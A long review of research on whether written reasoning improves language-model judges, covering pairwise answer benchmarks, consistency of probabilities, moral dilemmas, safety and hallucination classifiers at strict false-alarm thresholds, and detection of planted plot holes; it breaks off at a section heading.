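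Part of these gains comes from reasoning making the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. The 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders for 76.4% of mathematics and code pairs without reasoning, and for 96.4% with it. A lower threshold for finding fault can't explain the gains, because the judge compares two answers.

These figures make it possible to estimate how much of the gain comes from the order of the answers. A judge whose verdict changes with the order is right once and wrong once, so such a pair counts as half correct:

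accuracy = (share of pairs right in both orders) + ½ (share of pairs where the verdict changes)

For mathematics and code, the share of pairs where the verdict changed with the order of the answers fell by 20 points, which accounts for 10 of the 19 points gained in accuracy. The other 9 came from pairs that the judge had previously got wrong in both orders. For hard chat, about 4 points came from fewer verdicts changing with the order, and about 15 from pairs previously wrong in both orders. These splits are approximate because Jayarao and colleagues measured consistency on a sample of the pairs.

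They also tested whether irrelevant information changes the verdict, such as a remark that 90% of people prefer one of the answers, or that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter. On average, verdicts were more consistent with reasoning for every kind of distraction. The largest gain, from 73.9% to 83.5%, was for answers that another model had padded with extra words. But on hard chat questions, telling the judge that an answer came from a well-known system or a human expert affected its verdict slightly more when it reasoned.

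A judge can be consistent and still make the same mistake every time, but one that ignores padding is more likely to detect when the longer answer is wrong.

### Rules that reasoning can't supply

Reasoning improved accuracy very little on safety questions, where the better answer may be a refusal or a helpful reply to a question that only sounds dangerous. Giving the 4-billion-parameter model a written list of criteria raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the criteria raised accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%, while reasoning left it unchanged. The smallest model did slightly worse with the criteria, probably because it couldn't apply them.

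The criteria describe a good refusal, and under them refusing a harmless request is also a mistake. A judge can't work out such rules by reasoning more about two answers, because the rules depend on what the test's designers wanted. Seven labelled examples also gave higher accuracy on safety than reasoning did in all three models, presumably because the examples, like the criteria, show the judge what the standard is.

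The same may hold for rating stories, where a model also has to know how much one inconsistency should count.

### Checking a solution and weighing opinions

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little with questions about safety or factual knowledge, and sometimes made the models less accurate.

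An example from JudgeBench shows why mathematics benefits. Two answers disagree about how many times 7 divides into the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. With reasoning off, the judge preferred the more detailed answer, which had miscounted. With reasoning on, it did the calculation:

⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8

Seven of the numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 has two factors of 7. Once the judge had worked out the result, it only had to check which answer matched.

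In another case, the question was how to test a patient's sense of vibration. The judge chose the correct answer with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it criticised that answer for not fully explaining why one tuning fork is better than another, and chose the wrong answer instead. Zhang and colleagues describe this as reasoning that widens the evaluation and brings in irrelevant considerations. They picked such cases to illustrate patterns and don't report how often they occur.

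A further experiment supports the claim that reasoning sometimes replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one. The researchers trained a small network, called a router, to predict from the text alone whether a judge should reason about a particular pair. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge without reasoning and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the judge with reasoning. Alone, the judge without reasoning was 67.3% accurate and the judge with reasoning was 79.9% accurate. The router reached 80.9% at about 70% of the cost of always reasoning. It could beat the reasoning judge only because the other judge was right on some pairs that the reasoning judge got wrong. The gain was only one percentage point, but the router had to predict which pairs these were.

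De Langis and colleagues used the same two Llama models and found that the distilled one was no better at judging stories. The contrast illustrates how much the task matters, even though the two models have different weights. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the router's training data included many problems in mathematics and programming, the subjects for which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was mainly developed.

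The judges could not identify when they needed to reason. The three Qwen3 models answered yes more than 99.5% of the time when asked whether they should think step by step about a pair, so their answers did not show which pairs were difficult.

### Tests where both answers are right or both are wrong

A judge that can solve a mathematics problem can choose between a correct and an incorrect solution without evaluating either as a text. High accuracy on such pairs may therefore reflect problem-solving ability more than judgment. *Multi-Crit*, which tests judges on questions about images, removes this shortcut. For questions with a definite answer, Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs of responses that were both correct or both incorrect. The judge has to say which response is better by a single criterion, such as logical consistency, absence of invented details, or concision. Nine doctoral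 students supplied the reference judgments.

InternVL3.5 is a hybrid model, so the comparison uses the same weights with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 61.96% to 65.85% on responses to reasoning problems and from 59.09% to 61.04% on open-ended responses such as image descriptions. These gains of about 4 and 2 points are much smaller than the 19-point gain for mathematics and code on RewardBench. The missing shortcut may not be the only reason for the difference, because the models and tasks also differ in many other ways.

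Xiong and colleagues call the improvements clear and consistent, but the reasoning part has only 425 judgments and the other has 1,000. If we treat the judgments as independent, the standard errors of the two differences are about 3.3 and 2.2 points, so neither gain is clearly distinguishable from zero. An analysis that accounted for both modes judging the same items would be more precise.

Reasoning had a stronger effect on the benchmark's measure of trade-off sensitivity. One response is often better than another by one criterion but worse by a second, for instance more complete but less accurate. A judge that likes one response in general will tend to prefer it by every criterion. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of cases with conflicting criteria in which the judge changes its preference between at least one conflicting pair. In the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised it from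 44.7% to 62.1% for open-ended responses and from 54.1% to 69.7% for reasoning problems.

A judge that notices a conflict between criteria can still reach the wrong verdicts. Random guessing would get both criteria right in 25% of conflicts, and the judge's share rose only from 25.0% to 32.3% and from 28.8% to 39.2%.

Still, the result suggests that written reasoning can help a small model keep to the question it was asked. In the Mary study, this would mean rating a story's coherence separately from its quality. Writing about one criterion may keep a judge's general impression of the text from determining every rating.

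### Larger models

In the larger InternVL3.5, with 38 billion parameters, the benefit disappeared. Accuracy fell from 65.36% to 65.10% on open-ended responses and from 71.37% to 69.82% on reasoning problems, but both drops were within the range of chance. Qwen3-VL, which comes as separately trained "Instruct" and "Thinking" models, showed a similar contrast between sizes. At 8 billion parameters, the "Thinking" model was ahead by 6.5 points on open-ended responses and 13.8 points on reasoning problems. At 32 billion, it was 0.6 points behind on open-ended responses and 2.5 points ahead on reasoning problems.

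Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned to apply the criteria, so thinking adds little and may even amplify their biases. This is plausible, but only one of the two model families was tested using the same weights with thinking on and off. In that family, the 8-billion-parameter model gained too little from thinking to establish with much confidence that the benefit declines with size.

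In the text-only studies, the gain from reasoning does not decline steadily with size among smaller models. In the tests by Jayarao and colleagues, the average gain was about 10 points at every size. Zhang and colleagues found gains of 8.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 4.5 for the 4-billion one and 5.7 for the 8-billion one. They report that a separate measure, the further improvement available from always choosing the better of the two modes, does shrink as models grow.

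Percentage points can also be misleading here, because a judge that is already right 95% of the time can't gain ten more. The share of errors that reasoning removes is a fairer comparison:

share of errors removed = (accuracy on − accuracy off) / (100% − accuracy off)

From the smallest model to the largest, reasoning removed 28%, 25% and 32% of the errors in the models tested by Zhang and colleagues, and 21%, 32% and 51% in those tested by Jayarao and colleagues. Within this range of sizes, reasoning removed at least as large a share of the errors in the largest model as in the smallest. The decline in *Multi-Crit* could begin only above 8 billion parameters, or it could be specific to judging responses by subjective criteria.

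Reasoning can also add little when a model is already accurate without it. On ordinary chat questions, reasoning raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy by 19 points but the 4-billion-parameter model's by only one point, because the larger model was right 95% of the time without it. Boppana and colleagues found a similar difference between large and small models on recall questions.

### Longer reasoning about probabilities

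Comparing models with reasoning on and off doesn't show whether a model that already reasons would judge better if it reasoned more. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) offers some evidence on this from seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, all of which reasoned throughout.

Coherence here means that a model's probabilities agree with each other. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. From their records, a careful reader can work out that the probability of closure is 0.307 and that one paper, the Vigoum Gazette, has a probability of 0.258 of being a careful source. If the Gazette is careful, the plant closes with probability 0.114, and if it is careless, with probability 0.374. These numbers fit together:

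0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked each model for the probabilities in separate conversations, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. Potash measured incoherence as the gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer for the closure and the value implied by its other answers. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

The two most coherent models reasoned the least. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and had an average gap of 0.08, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 500 and had a gap of 0.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and had the third-smallest gap, 0.15. Three others used between 4,400 and 7,200 and had gaps of 0.21 to 0.26. Because these models come from different developers, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning.

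Potash therefore also compared answers from the same model. Some questions came in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"), and a model might write more for one wording than another. The wordings that produced more reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers. The correlations between reasoning length and the size of the gap were between −0.08 and +0.13 across the seven models, and every 95% interval included zero.

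The test controls well for question difficulty, which otherwise makes traces longer and answers worse. But the three wordings mean the same thing, and the length of the reasoning was left to vary on its own, so the test can't show what would happen if a model had to answer with no reasoning or with a tenth as much. Some of the intervals also extend to 0.28, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

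In this experiment, consistency and accuracy tended to go together. Within every model, the answers with larger gaps were further from the true probabilities. But a model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still not fit the evidence. Potash didn't test whether wordings that produced more reasoning gave more accurate answers, so the result limits only the claim that longer reasoning makes a model's probabilities more consistent.

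### Moral verdicts without a correct answer

Madur's dilemmas cover runaway trolleys, loyalty to friends, and the use of autonomous weapons. They have no agreed solutions, and Madur supplies none, so the experiment can show whether reasoning changes a model's verdicts and makes different models agree more often, but not whether it makes the verdicts more accurate.

Reasoning changed few of the models' verdicts. Madur asked each model about each dilemma three times with reasoning on and three times with it off, then compared the majority verdicts. These differed on 1% of the dilemmas for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. These figures may exaggerate the effect, because a model's three answers in the same mode also disagreed on up to 7% of the dilemmas. Claude's low figure is unsurprising, since it wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning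 on average. The models more often changed the ethical theory they named as the basis of their verdict, in 9% to 19% of cases.

Agreement among the five models was nearly the same in both modes (Krippendorff's α was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on). Madur emphasises a subset of 21 dilemmas on which the models disagreed when reasoning was off. On these dilemmas, the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with reasoning. Madur notes that this increase (p = 0.026) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of analyses.

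A more basic problem with the subset is that Madur chose the dilemmas because the models disagreed on them in one condition. Some of that disagreement must be due to chance, so it would tend to shrink in any second test, even one without reasoning. The remaining 79 dilemmas began with perfect agreement, which could only fall. If it had stayed perfect with reasoning on, the overall α would have risen to about 0.84. The actual value of 0.79 implies that agreement on those dilemmas fell from all ten pairs of models to an average of about 9.7. Random variation would tend to produce both changes. Repeating the test with reasoning off would show how much of the apparent convergence remains after accounting for chance.

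Higher agreement wouldn't show better judgment either, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. But the study's results still matter for tests that have a correct answer. If a few percent of verdicts change between runs anyway, a one- or two-point difference in accuracy between reasoning on and off is hard to interpret without repeated runs of both.

### Task type, model size and newer models

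The table lists the comparisons that used the same weights in both modes and had a correct answer. Scores are percentages of correct choices between two responses, and differences are in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Date | Off | On | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Qwen3 4B | September 2025 | 95.11 | 96.09 | +0.98 | Jayarao and colleagues |
| Hard chat | Qwen3 4B | September 2025 | 60.09 | 78.78 | +18.69 | Jayarao and colleagues |
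| Safety | Qwen3 4B | September 2025 | 84.19 | 87.70 | +3.51 | Jayarao and colleagues |
| Mathematics and code | Qwen3 4B | September 2025 | 77.06 | 96.08 | +19.02 | Jayarao and colleagues |
| Open-ended responses to images | InternVL3.5 8B | November 2025 | 59.09 | 61.04 | +1.95 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Open-ended responses to images | InternVL3.5 38B | November 2025 | 65.36 | 65.10 | −0.26 | Xiong and colleagues |
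| Reasoning about images | InternVL3.5 8B | November 2025 | 61.96 | 65.85 | +3.89 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Reasoning about images | InternVL3.5 38B | November 2025 | 71.37 | 69.82 | −1.55 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Mixed judging tasks | Qwen3 1.7B | May 2026 | 70.04 | 78.35 | +8.31 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mixed judging tasks | Qwen3 4B | May 2026 | 81.96 | 86.50 | +4.54 | Zhang and colleagues |
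| Mixed judging tasks | Qwen3 8B | May 2026 | 82.20 | 87.86 | +5.66 | Zhang and colleagues |

Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. This has held up well in these newer models, and it applies to judging solutions as well as solving problems. The main exception is hard chat, which contains few calculations. Some of its pairs, however, contrast a polished answer that ignores the instruction with a plainer one that follows it, and a judge can check step by step whether an answer follows the instruction. Reasoning may therefore help when there is something the judge can verify, even if the text contains no mathematics.

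That would fit the prediction that reasoning helps more with reconstructing a timetable than with Mary's order, but none of the experiments in the table tests this directly. They also don't show how reasoning affects a judge that sees one text at a time and can lower its threshold, such as a safety filter or a model looking for plot holes.

The evidence that the benefit shrinks with model size is weaker, because it comes from a few models with at most 38 billion parameters. Madur and Potash tested models much closer to the current frontier, but one of their experiments has no correct answers and the other has no condition without reasoning. Running GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 on the same pairs of answers with different amounts of reasoning, down to the lowest setting, would show whether reasoning improves accuracy in models that make far fewer mistakes to begin with, as it did for the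 small Qwen3 judges.

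## Hits and false alarms when the decision threshold is varied

A safety filter judges one message at a time, so unlike a judge that compares two answers, it can flag too many. A filter that wrongly blocks 10% of harmless questions is of little use to most companies, even if it catches every dangerous one. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measured how many bad items models catch with and without reasoning when they may wrongly flag no more than 1% of sound ones.

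In one task, safety detection, a model labels a user's message, or an AI's response to one, as safe or unsafe. In the other, hallucination detection, it reads a question, a reference passage and an answer, and has to reject the answer if it contradicts the passage or adds information that isn't in it. Hallucination detection is similar to finding a contradiction in a story, except that the model is given the sentences to check.

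Five were ordinary models that reason only when asked: Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reason by default, and the researchers switched this off with an empty reasoning block. They also tested three models with extra training for the task: a Llama 3 8B that they fine-tuned for safety themselves, and two existing hallucination detectors, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B.

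### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A written verdict can't be made stricter or more lenient afterwards, so the researchers needed a graded score. With reasoning off, they began the model's answer for it, stopped where the label had to come next, and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". With reasoning on, they let the model finish its reasoning and then did the same. In both cases,

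score = p(Unsafe) / (p(Safe) + p(Unsafe))

The ordinary verdict is "unsafe" if the score is above 0.5. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is the share of unsafe messages that score above a threshold exceeded by only 1% of safe messages. In a test with 1,000 safe and 500 unsafe messages, that threshold is the eleventh-highest score among the safe messages, so that only ten of them lie above it. If 200 unsafe messages also score above it, recall is 40%.

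Only the order of the scores affects recall here, so the usual ways of correcting an overconfident model, which make every score less extreme without changing the order, can't improve it. The measure also depends on very few items. In a test with 100 safe messages, only one is allowed to exceed the threshold, so one mislabeled message could determine the result.

### Accuracy rises and recall falls

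With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety model was 80.6% accurate. It caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. When the threshold was strict enough that it flagged only 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. Without reasoning, the model was less accurate overall, at 76.9%, but caught 40.0% of unsafe texts at the same false positive rate. If 5% of incoming texts were unsafe, about 68% of its flags at that rate would be correct without reasoning, compared with about 42% with it.

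The table shows averages over nine safety datasets and six hallucination datasets, with reasoning off and then on.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives (%) | Recall at 5% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, safety | 76.9 → 80.6 | 0.884 → 0.855 | 40.0 → 13.8 | 62.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, safety | 80.5 → 81.8 | 0.879 → 0.882 | 36.1 → 24.1 | 62.5 → 57.8 |
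| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4 → 80.6 | 0.872 → 0.858 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 59.1 → 40.2 |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9 → 83.0 | 0.843 → 0.876 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 59.0 → 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, hallucination | 81.7 → 83.8 | 0.889 → 0.906 | 51.0 → 32.6 | 64.1 → 65.4 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4 → 85.8 | 0.889 → 0.921 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 65.6 → 69.1 |

Average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was lower with reasoning for every model on both tasks, although K2-Think lost only one point on hallucination detection. For QwQ-32B on safety, the paper also reports a less extreme pair of figures, 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it, from a prompt that asked the model to state its confidence along with the label. Asking for confidence doubled recall with reasoning on and barely changed it with reasoning off.

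Chegini and colleagues summarise their results as a trade-off between accuracy and recall at strict thresholds. But the two tasks differ more than this summary suggests when compared by AUC, which covers all thresholds. On safety, reasoning lowered the AUC of the fine-tuned model and of six of the other eight, and raised it by at most 0.003 for the remaining two. Reasoning therefore didn't make these models better overall at separating safe from unsafe texts. Where accuracy still rose, the main reason must be that 0.5 was a better threshold for the scores with reasoning on. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, the fine-tuned model without reasoning had an AUC of 0.950 and an accuracy of only 67%, so its scores ranked the texts very well but the threshold was badly placed.

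On hallucination detection, reasoning raised the AUC of both Lynx models and of the five largest other models, which is a real gain in sensitivity. But the ROC curves with and without reasoning cross, so reasoning gives better results at lenient thresholds and worse results at strict ones, a difference that a single value of d' can't describe. For Lynx-8B, the curves cross between false positive rates of 3% and 5%.

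The loss at 1% is also less general on this task than the averages suggest, because they weight each dataset by size and HaluEval accounts for about two thirds of the total. If all six datasets count equally, the three reasoning models do about as well with reasoning as without it. QwQ-32B scores 29.7% without reasoning and 28.8% with it, the distilled Qwen 30.0% and 30.2%, and K2-Think 31.2% and 28.5%. On safety, by contrast, QwQ-32B did worse with reasoning on all nine datasets.

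### Polarised scores

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarised confidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned safety model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, many more scores, including those for wrong verdicts, were between 0.3 and 0.7.

A simple calculation shows why this hurts at strict thresholds. Suppose that reasoning puts every flagged item close to 1 and that the order within this group is random. A stricter threshold then removes hits and false alarms in the same proportion:

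recall at 1% ≈ hit rate × 1% / false positive rate

On the ToxicChat dataset, the fine-tuned model caught 88.4% of unsafe messages and flagged 6.7% of safe ones, so the formula gives 13%. The actual figure was 27.3%, so differences between scores close to 1 still helped somewhat to distinguish unsafe messages from safe ones. On HarmBench, the formula gives 2%, but the model caught none of the unsafe responses because some safe responses had the highest scores.

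The formula also helps to explain the clearest exception, the hallucination dataset CovidQA, because polarisation does little harm if a model is rarely wrong about sound items. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall there from 26.6% to 70.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate. With reasoning on, the model flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers, so the threshold had to remove few false alarms to reach 1%. Even if the flagged answers had been ranked at random, recall would have been 38%. The distilled Qwen and K2-Think improved by similar amounts, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models by less. The smaller ordinary models and both Lynx models did worse with reasoning.

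To see how confidence develops, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the label probabilities. In one example, Llama 3 8B judges a harmless ToxicChat message, and its probability of "unsafe" climbs from 9% at the start to 99% as it reasons. Averaged over many false positives, confidence also rises steadily towards certainty for Llama 3 8B on both tasks, Qwen2.5 7B on safety and the fine-tuned safety model.

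These averages cover only false positives, meaning sound items whose score ended above 0.5. If some of them started low, the average had to rise. The curves don't show what reasoning does to a typical sound item, and another result in the paper suggests that it often helps. With reasoning off, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning on, it cleared 705 of these and flagged 63 new ones. That reduced false alarms to 453, though the model could be very confident in those that remained. Its average accuracy on safety still fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, presumably because it missed more of the unsafe texts.

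Rising confidence is also not in itself a sign of error. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found that confidence in the final answer tended to be high early on when the model's reasoning relied on a shortcut, and to grow gradually when the reasoning was sound. To show that reasoning inflates errors in particular, Chegini and colleagues would need the same curves for correct flags and for sound items that the model cleared.

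### Confidence stated in words

The researchers also had QwQ-32B state its confidence in each safety label as a number from 0 to 100, and used that number as the score. With this score, reasoning helped on average, raising recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 10.0% to 15.5%. Most of the improvement came from two datasets, XSTest (from 0% to 42.3%) and OpenAI Moderation (from 5.2% to 29.0%). On four of the nine datasets, recall was zero even with reasoning.

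Zeros occur because a model tends to repeat a few confidence values. If it gives 2% of the safe messages a confidence of 95 in the label "unsafe" and gives no message a higher value, any threshold flags either all of those safe messages or none of them. The only way to keep the false alarm rate within 1% is then to flag nothing.

Without reasoning, label probabilities make much better scores than stated confidence, averaging 30.6% against 10.0%. The advantage nearly disappears with reasoning, where the averages are 16.8% and 15.5%. Chegini and colleagues' conclusion that label probabilities are much better therefore holds only without reasoning.

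### One chain or many

With reasoning off, the score is p(unsafe | text), but with reasoning on, it is p(unsafe | text, reasoning) for the one chain of reasoning that the model happened to write. If that chain concludes that the message asks for help with a crime, the label "Unsafe" is almost certain to follow, so the polarisation is partly a result of how the researchers read the score.

The equivalent of the reasoning-off score would be the average over all the chains that the model might write, as in the sum over reasoning traces in the section on theory. A researcher can estimate it by sampling K chains:

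score = (1/K) Σ p(unsafe | text, chain k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every chain ends in a nearly certain verdict, and that the verdict is "unsafe" in 10% of chains about each safe text and 70% of chains about each unsafe text. With one chain per text, the false positive rate is 10% and recall is 70%. If the flagged texts are ranked in random order, raising the threshold to reduce the false positive rate to 1% also reduces recall to 7%. With ten chains per text, flagging texts that receive at least five "unsafe" verdicts gives a false positive rate of 0.16% and a recall of 95%.

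How much averaging helps depends largely on whether the false alarms differ from one chain to the next. If the model got the same 10% of safe texts wrong in every chain, averaging wouldn't help.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had already averaged over chains in *Generative Verifiers*, where they trained models to check solutions to mathematics problems and took the average probability of "Yes, the answer is correct" over 32 chains. In one example, the printed chain identifies an algebra mistake in a solution and ends in "No", but the average probability of "Yes" is 0.438, so many of the other chains must have accepted the solution. This uncertainty isn't visible from the printed chain alone. The paper used the scores to pick the best of several solutions, but didn't measure recall at a low false positive rate.

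Later studies differ on how much chains vary. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, sampled ten chains for each pair of answers and used the share that agreed as the judge's confidence. For pairs rated by people, this confidence differed from the judge's accuracy by an average of about 8 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and about 23 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Llama judges tended to be overconfident on this measure, meaning their chains often agreed on the wrong verdict.

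Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found even less variation in a small safety model trained to reason before its verdict. Sampling new chains and taking the majority verdict changed the result for only 5% of inputs. This suggests averaging would leave most of its errors uncorrected, although 5% isn't negligible when the permitted false positive rate is 1%. The verdict may also depend heavily on how a chain begins. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which studied models' own decisions to refuse requests, reports that once the opening of the reasoning is fixed, different continuations tend to lead to the same decision. Researchers who want chains that differ should therefore sample them from the first word.

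Na's study also partly replicates the low recall. At a 1% false-positive rate, the reasoning model caught 10.1% of harmful texts, and a smaller classifier that outputs only a label caught 44.8%. The two models are different kinds of network, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. In a better-controlled comparison, Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama on the same data with and without reasoning. The two versions had almost identical F1 scores, 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are right, and Na doesn't report the two versions' recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

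Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Apple experiment with scores averaged over many chains, which would directly test whether recall at 1% recovers. The results so far show that one chain's label probability is a poor score for a strict threshold, but not that reasoning destroys the information needed for a good one.

### The full distribution of judgments

The same problem affects ratings. When a model rates a text from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each number but writes only one number. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most probable rating (the mode) with the average of all ratings weighted by their probabilities (the mean). They tested GPT-4o and three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

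The mode did worse mainly because it produced ties. When Llama 3.1 8B rated answers one at a time without reasoning, its most likely rating was the same for both answers in a pair 35% of the time. The mean was still higher for the right answer in 69% of these cases. This may be relevant to the Mary study, in which Qwen2.5 7B's average ratings of coherent and incoherent stories were nearly identical, because the probabilities behind those ratings might have differed more.

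Wang and colleagues then added a brief explanation before the rating. The distributions became narrower in every setting for which they report the spread. For GPT-4o's ratings of single answers on RewardBench, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy often fell as well. When the judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, accuracy was higher without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, again rating single answers, the explanation lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7% with the mean, but only from 72.2% to 69.6% with the mode. The explanation therefore did the most damage to the graded information that the mode ignores. For GPT-4o, accuracy with the mean fell only slightly, from 88.0% to 87.4%.

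The small judges did need to reason when they had to pick the better of two answers directly. When Llama wrote no explanation, its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%. Asking for a score for each answer in the same prompt recovered much of the loss, perhaps because the scores serve as an intermediate step.

These results support the polarisation account but share its weakness. Wang and colleagues used one explanation per judgment, which the model produced by always taking the most probable token, and they note that they didn't try combining many. They compared the whole distribution without reasoning with the distribution given one particular explanation, and the second would tend to be narrower anyway.

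Newer work still finds that graded scores have an advantage over single verdicts. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that scores based on the full distribution over ratings usually outperform the single most probable rating. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes the same point about yes/no verdicts, which reduce the judge's probability to one bit and discard most of the information about how items rank.

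### Combining both modes and demanding certainty

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% to 79.2%, compared with 70.6% for reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning. Averaging probably helps because, when reasoning has put many items close to 1, their order in the average depends almost entirely on the score without reasoning, which is more finely graded. The run without reasoning adds very little computation.

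The researchers write that the average consistently matches or improves on the better mode, but their results on safety are more mixed. On this task, averaging mostly undoes the harm from reasoning. For Qwen2.5 32B, the average reached 33.0% recall at 1%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning, and for Llama 3 8B it was slightly less accurate than no reasoning. In the other ordinary models, the average's recall at 1% was within two points of the score without reasoning.

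The other remedy is an instruction to answer "unsafe" only if the model is at least a certain percentage sure. With reasoning on and a required certainty of 90%, recall at a 1% false positive rate on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. A shift in threshold alone couldn't have produced this gain, because the false positive rate was fixed. The instruction must have changed how the model ranked the items, perhaps because the model reasoned about whether a case was clear enough. With reasoning off, the instruction's effect was smaller and less consistent, but recall generally remained higher than with reasoning on. The researchers tested this remedy only on safety, and a user would have to find the best percentage on separate data.

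### Newer and larger models

Neither study tests a current frontier model. The Apple study's models date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 70 billion parameters, and Na's 2026 models are much smaller. The simple formula suggests that polarised scores would not be a disadvantage for a frontier model that, with reasoning on, flags fewer than 1% of sound items at its ordinary threshold, because it would already meet the strict requirement. The CovidQA results fit this prediction, since the larger general-purpose models gained from reasoning and the smaller ones lost, but they come from a single dataset.

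Wrong labels in the test set become a bigger problem as models improve. If 2% of the texts labelled "safe" are really unsafe, a very good judge will give them high scores. A threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at 1% will then exclude many of the texts that the judge would otherwise flag correctly. A model that confidently reaches the right verdict on the mislabelled texts would therefore do worse than a less confident one. Before concluding that reasoning harms a frontier model at a 1% false-alarm rate, researchers would need to reread the few texts in each dataset that are labelled "safe" but have the highest scores.

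## Invented contradictions in error-finding tasks

In an error-finding task, the model has to point out the supposed flaw, so a reader can check whether the text contains it. A false alarm from a safety filter is only a label and doesn't show why the model flagged the text. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) planted plot holes in old tales and tested whether language models could find them.

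### Planting a plot hole

The researchers chose one kind of plot hole, the continuity error, in which a statement conflicts with what the rest of the story establishes. If F is the set of everything a story states, a statement φ in F is a continuity error when

F without φ is true ⇒ φ is false

Their fuller definition adds the beliefs that readers bring to the story. In *Citizen Kane*, reporters try to find out what Kane's dying word meant, although he died alone. The film contradicts itself only if we assume that nobody hears the last words of a man who dies alone. A judge therefore has to decide which everyday assumptions apply, and a wrong choice can lead the judge to find a contradiction in a sound story.

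To plant an error, a language model divides a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes. It rates how much each fact matters to the later plot, and the researchers keep those of middling importance, because negating a trivial fact would change nothing and negating a central one would make the story nonsensical. A model then rewrites the story as if one of these facts were false, and the researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third. They keep the result only if a model finds a contradiction in the changed lines in at least four of five attempts. At least three people then read each remaining story, and a majority has to agree that the error is real. About 70% of the stories passed this check.

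In one of the tales, a family has to leave its house to trolls every Christmas Eve and sets out porridge, fish and sausages for them. In the altered version, the trolls look around "puzzled, not finding their usual feast".

The main test set has 207 altered and 207 original stories, averaging 731 words. In a second set of 200 fairy tales, each 1,200 to 4,000 words long, 97 are altered. The paper's lead author checked about two thirds of these longer stories alone.

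The models had to decide whether each story contained an error (classification) and quote both the faulty lines and the earlier lines they contradict (localisation). For localisation, a model earns one point if it correctly reports that a story has no error, or if it correctly reports an error and its quotations include the right lines. A model that never reports an error scores about 0.50, because about half the stories have none.

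A model can get credit for an invented contradiction when it is scored only on whether it classifies a story as containing an error. In the troll story, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the problem with the feast but objected that a traveller's bear had become the property of Halvor, the owner of the house. Halvor only pretends to have the bear, to frighten the trolls away. Because the story does contain an error, the model's classification still counts as correct despite the mistaken objection.

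### Reasoning effort and false alarms

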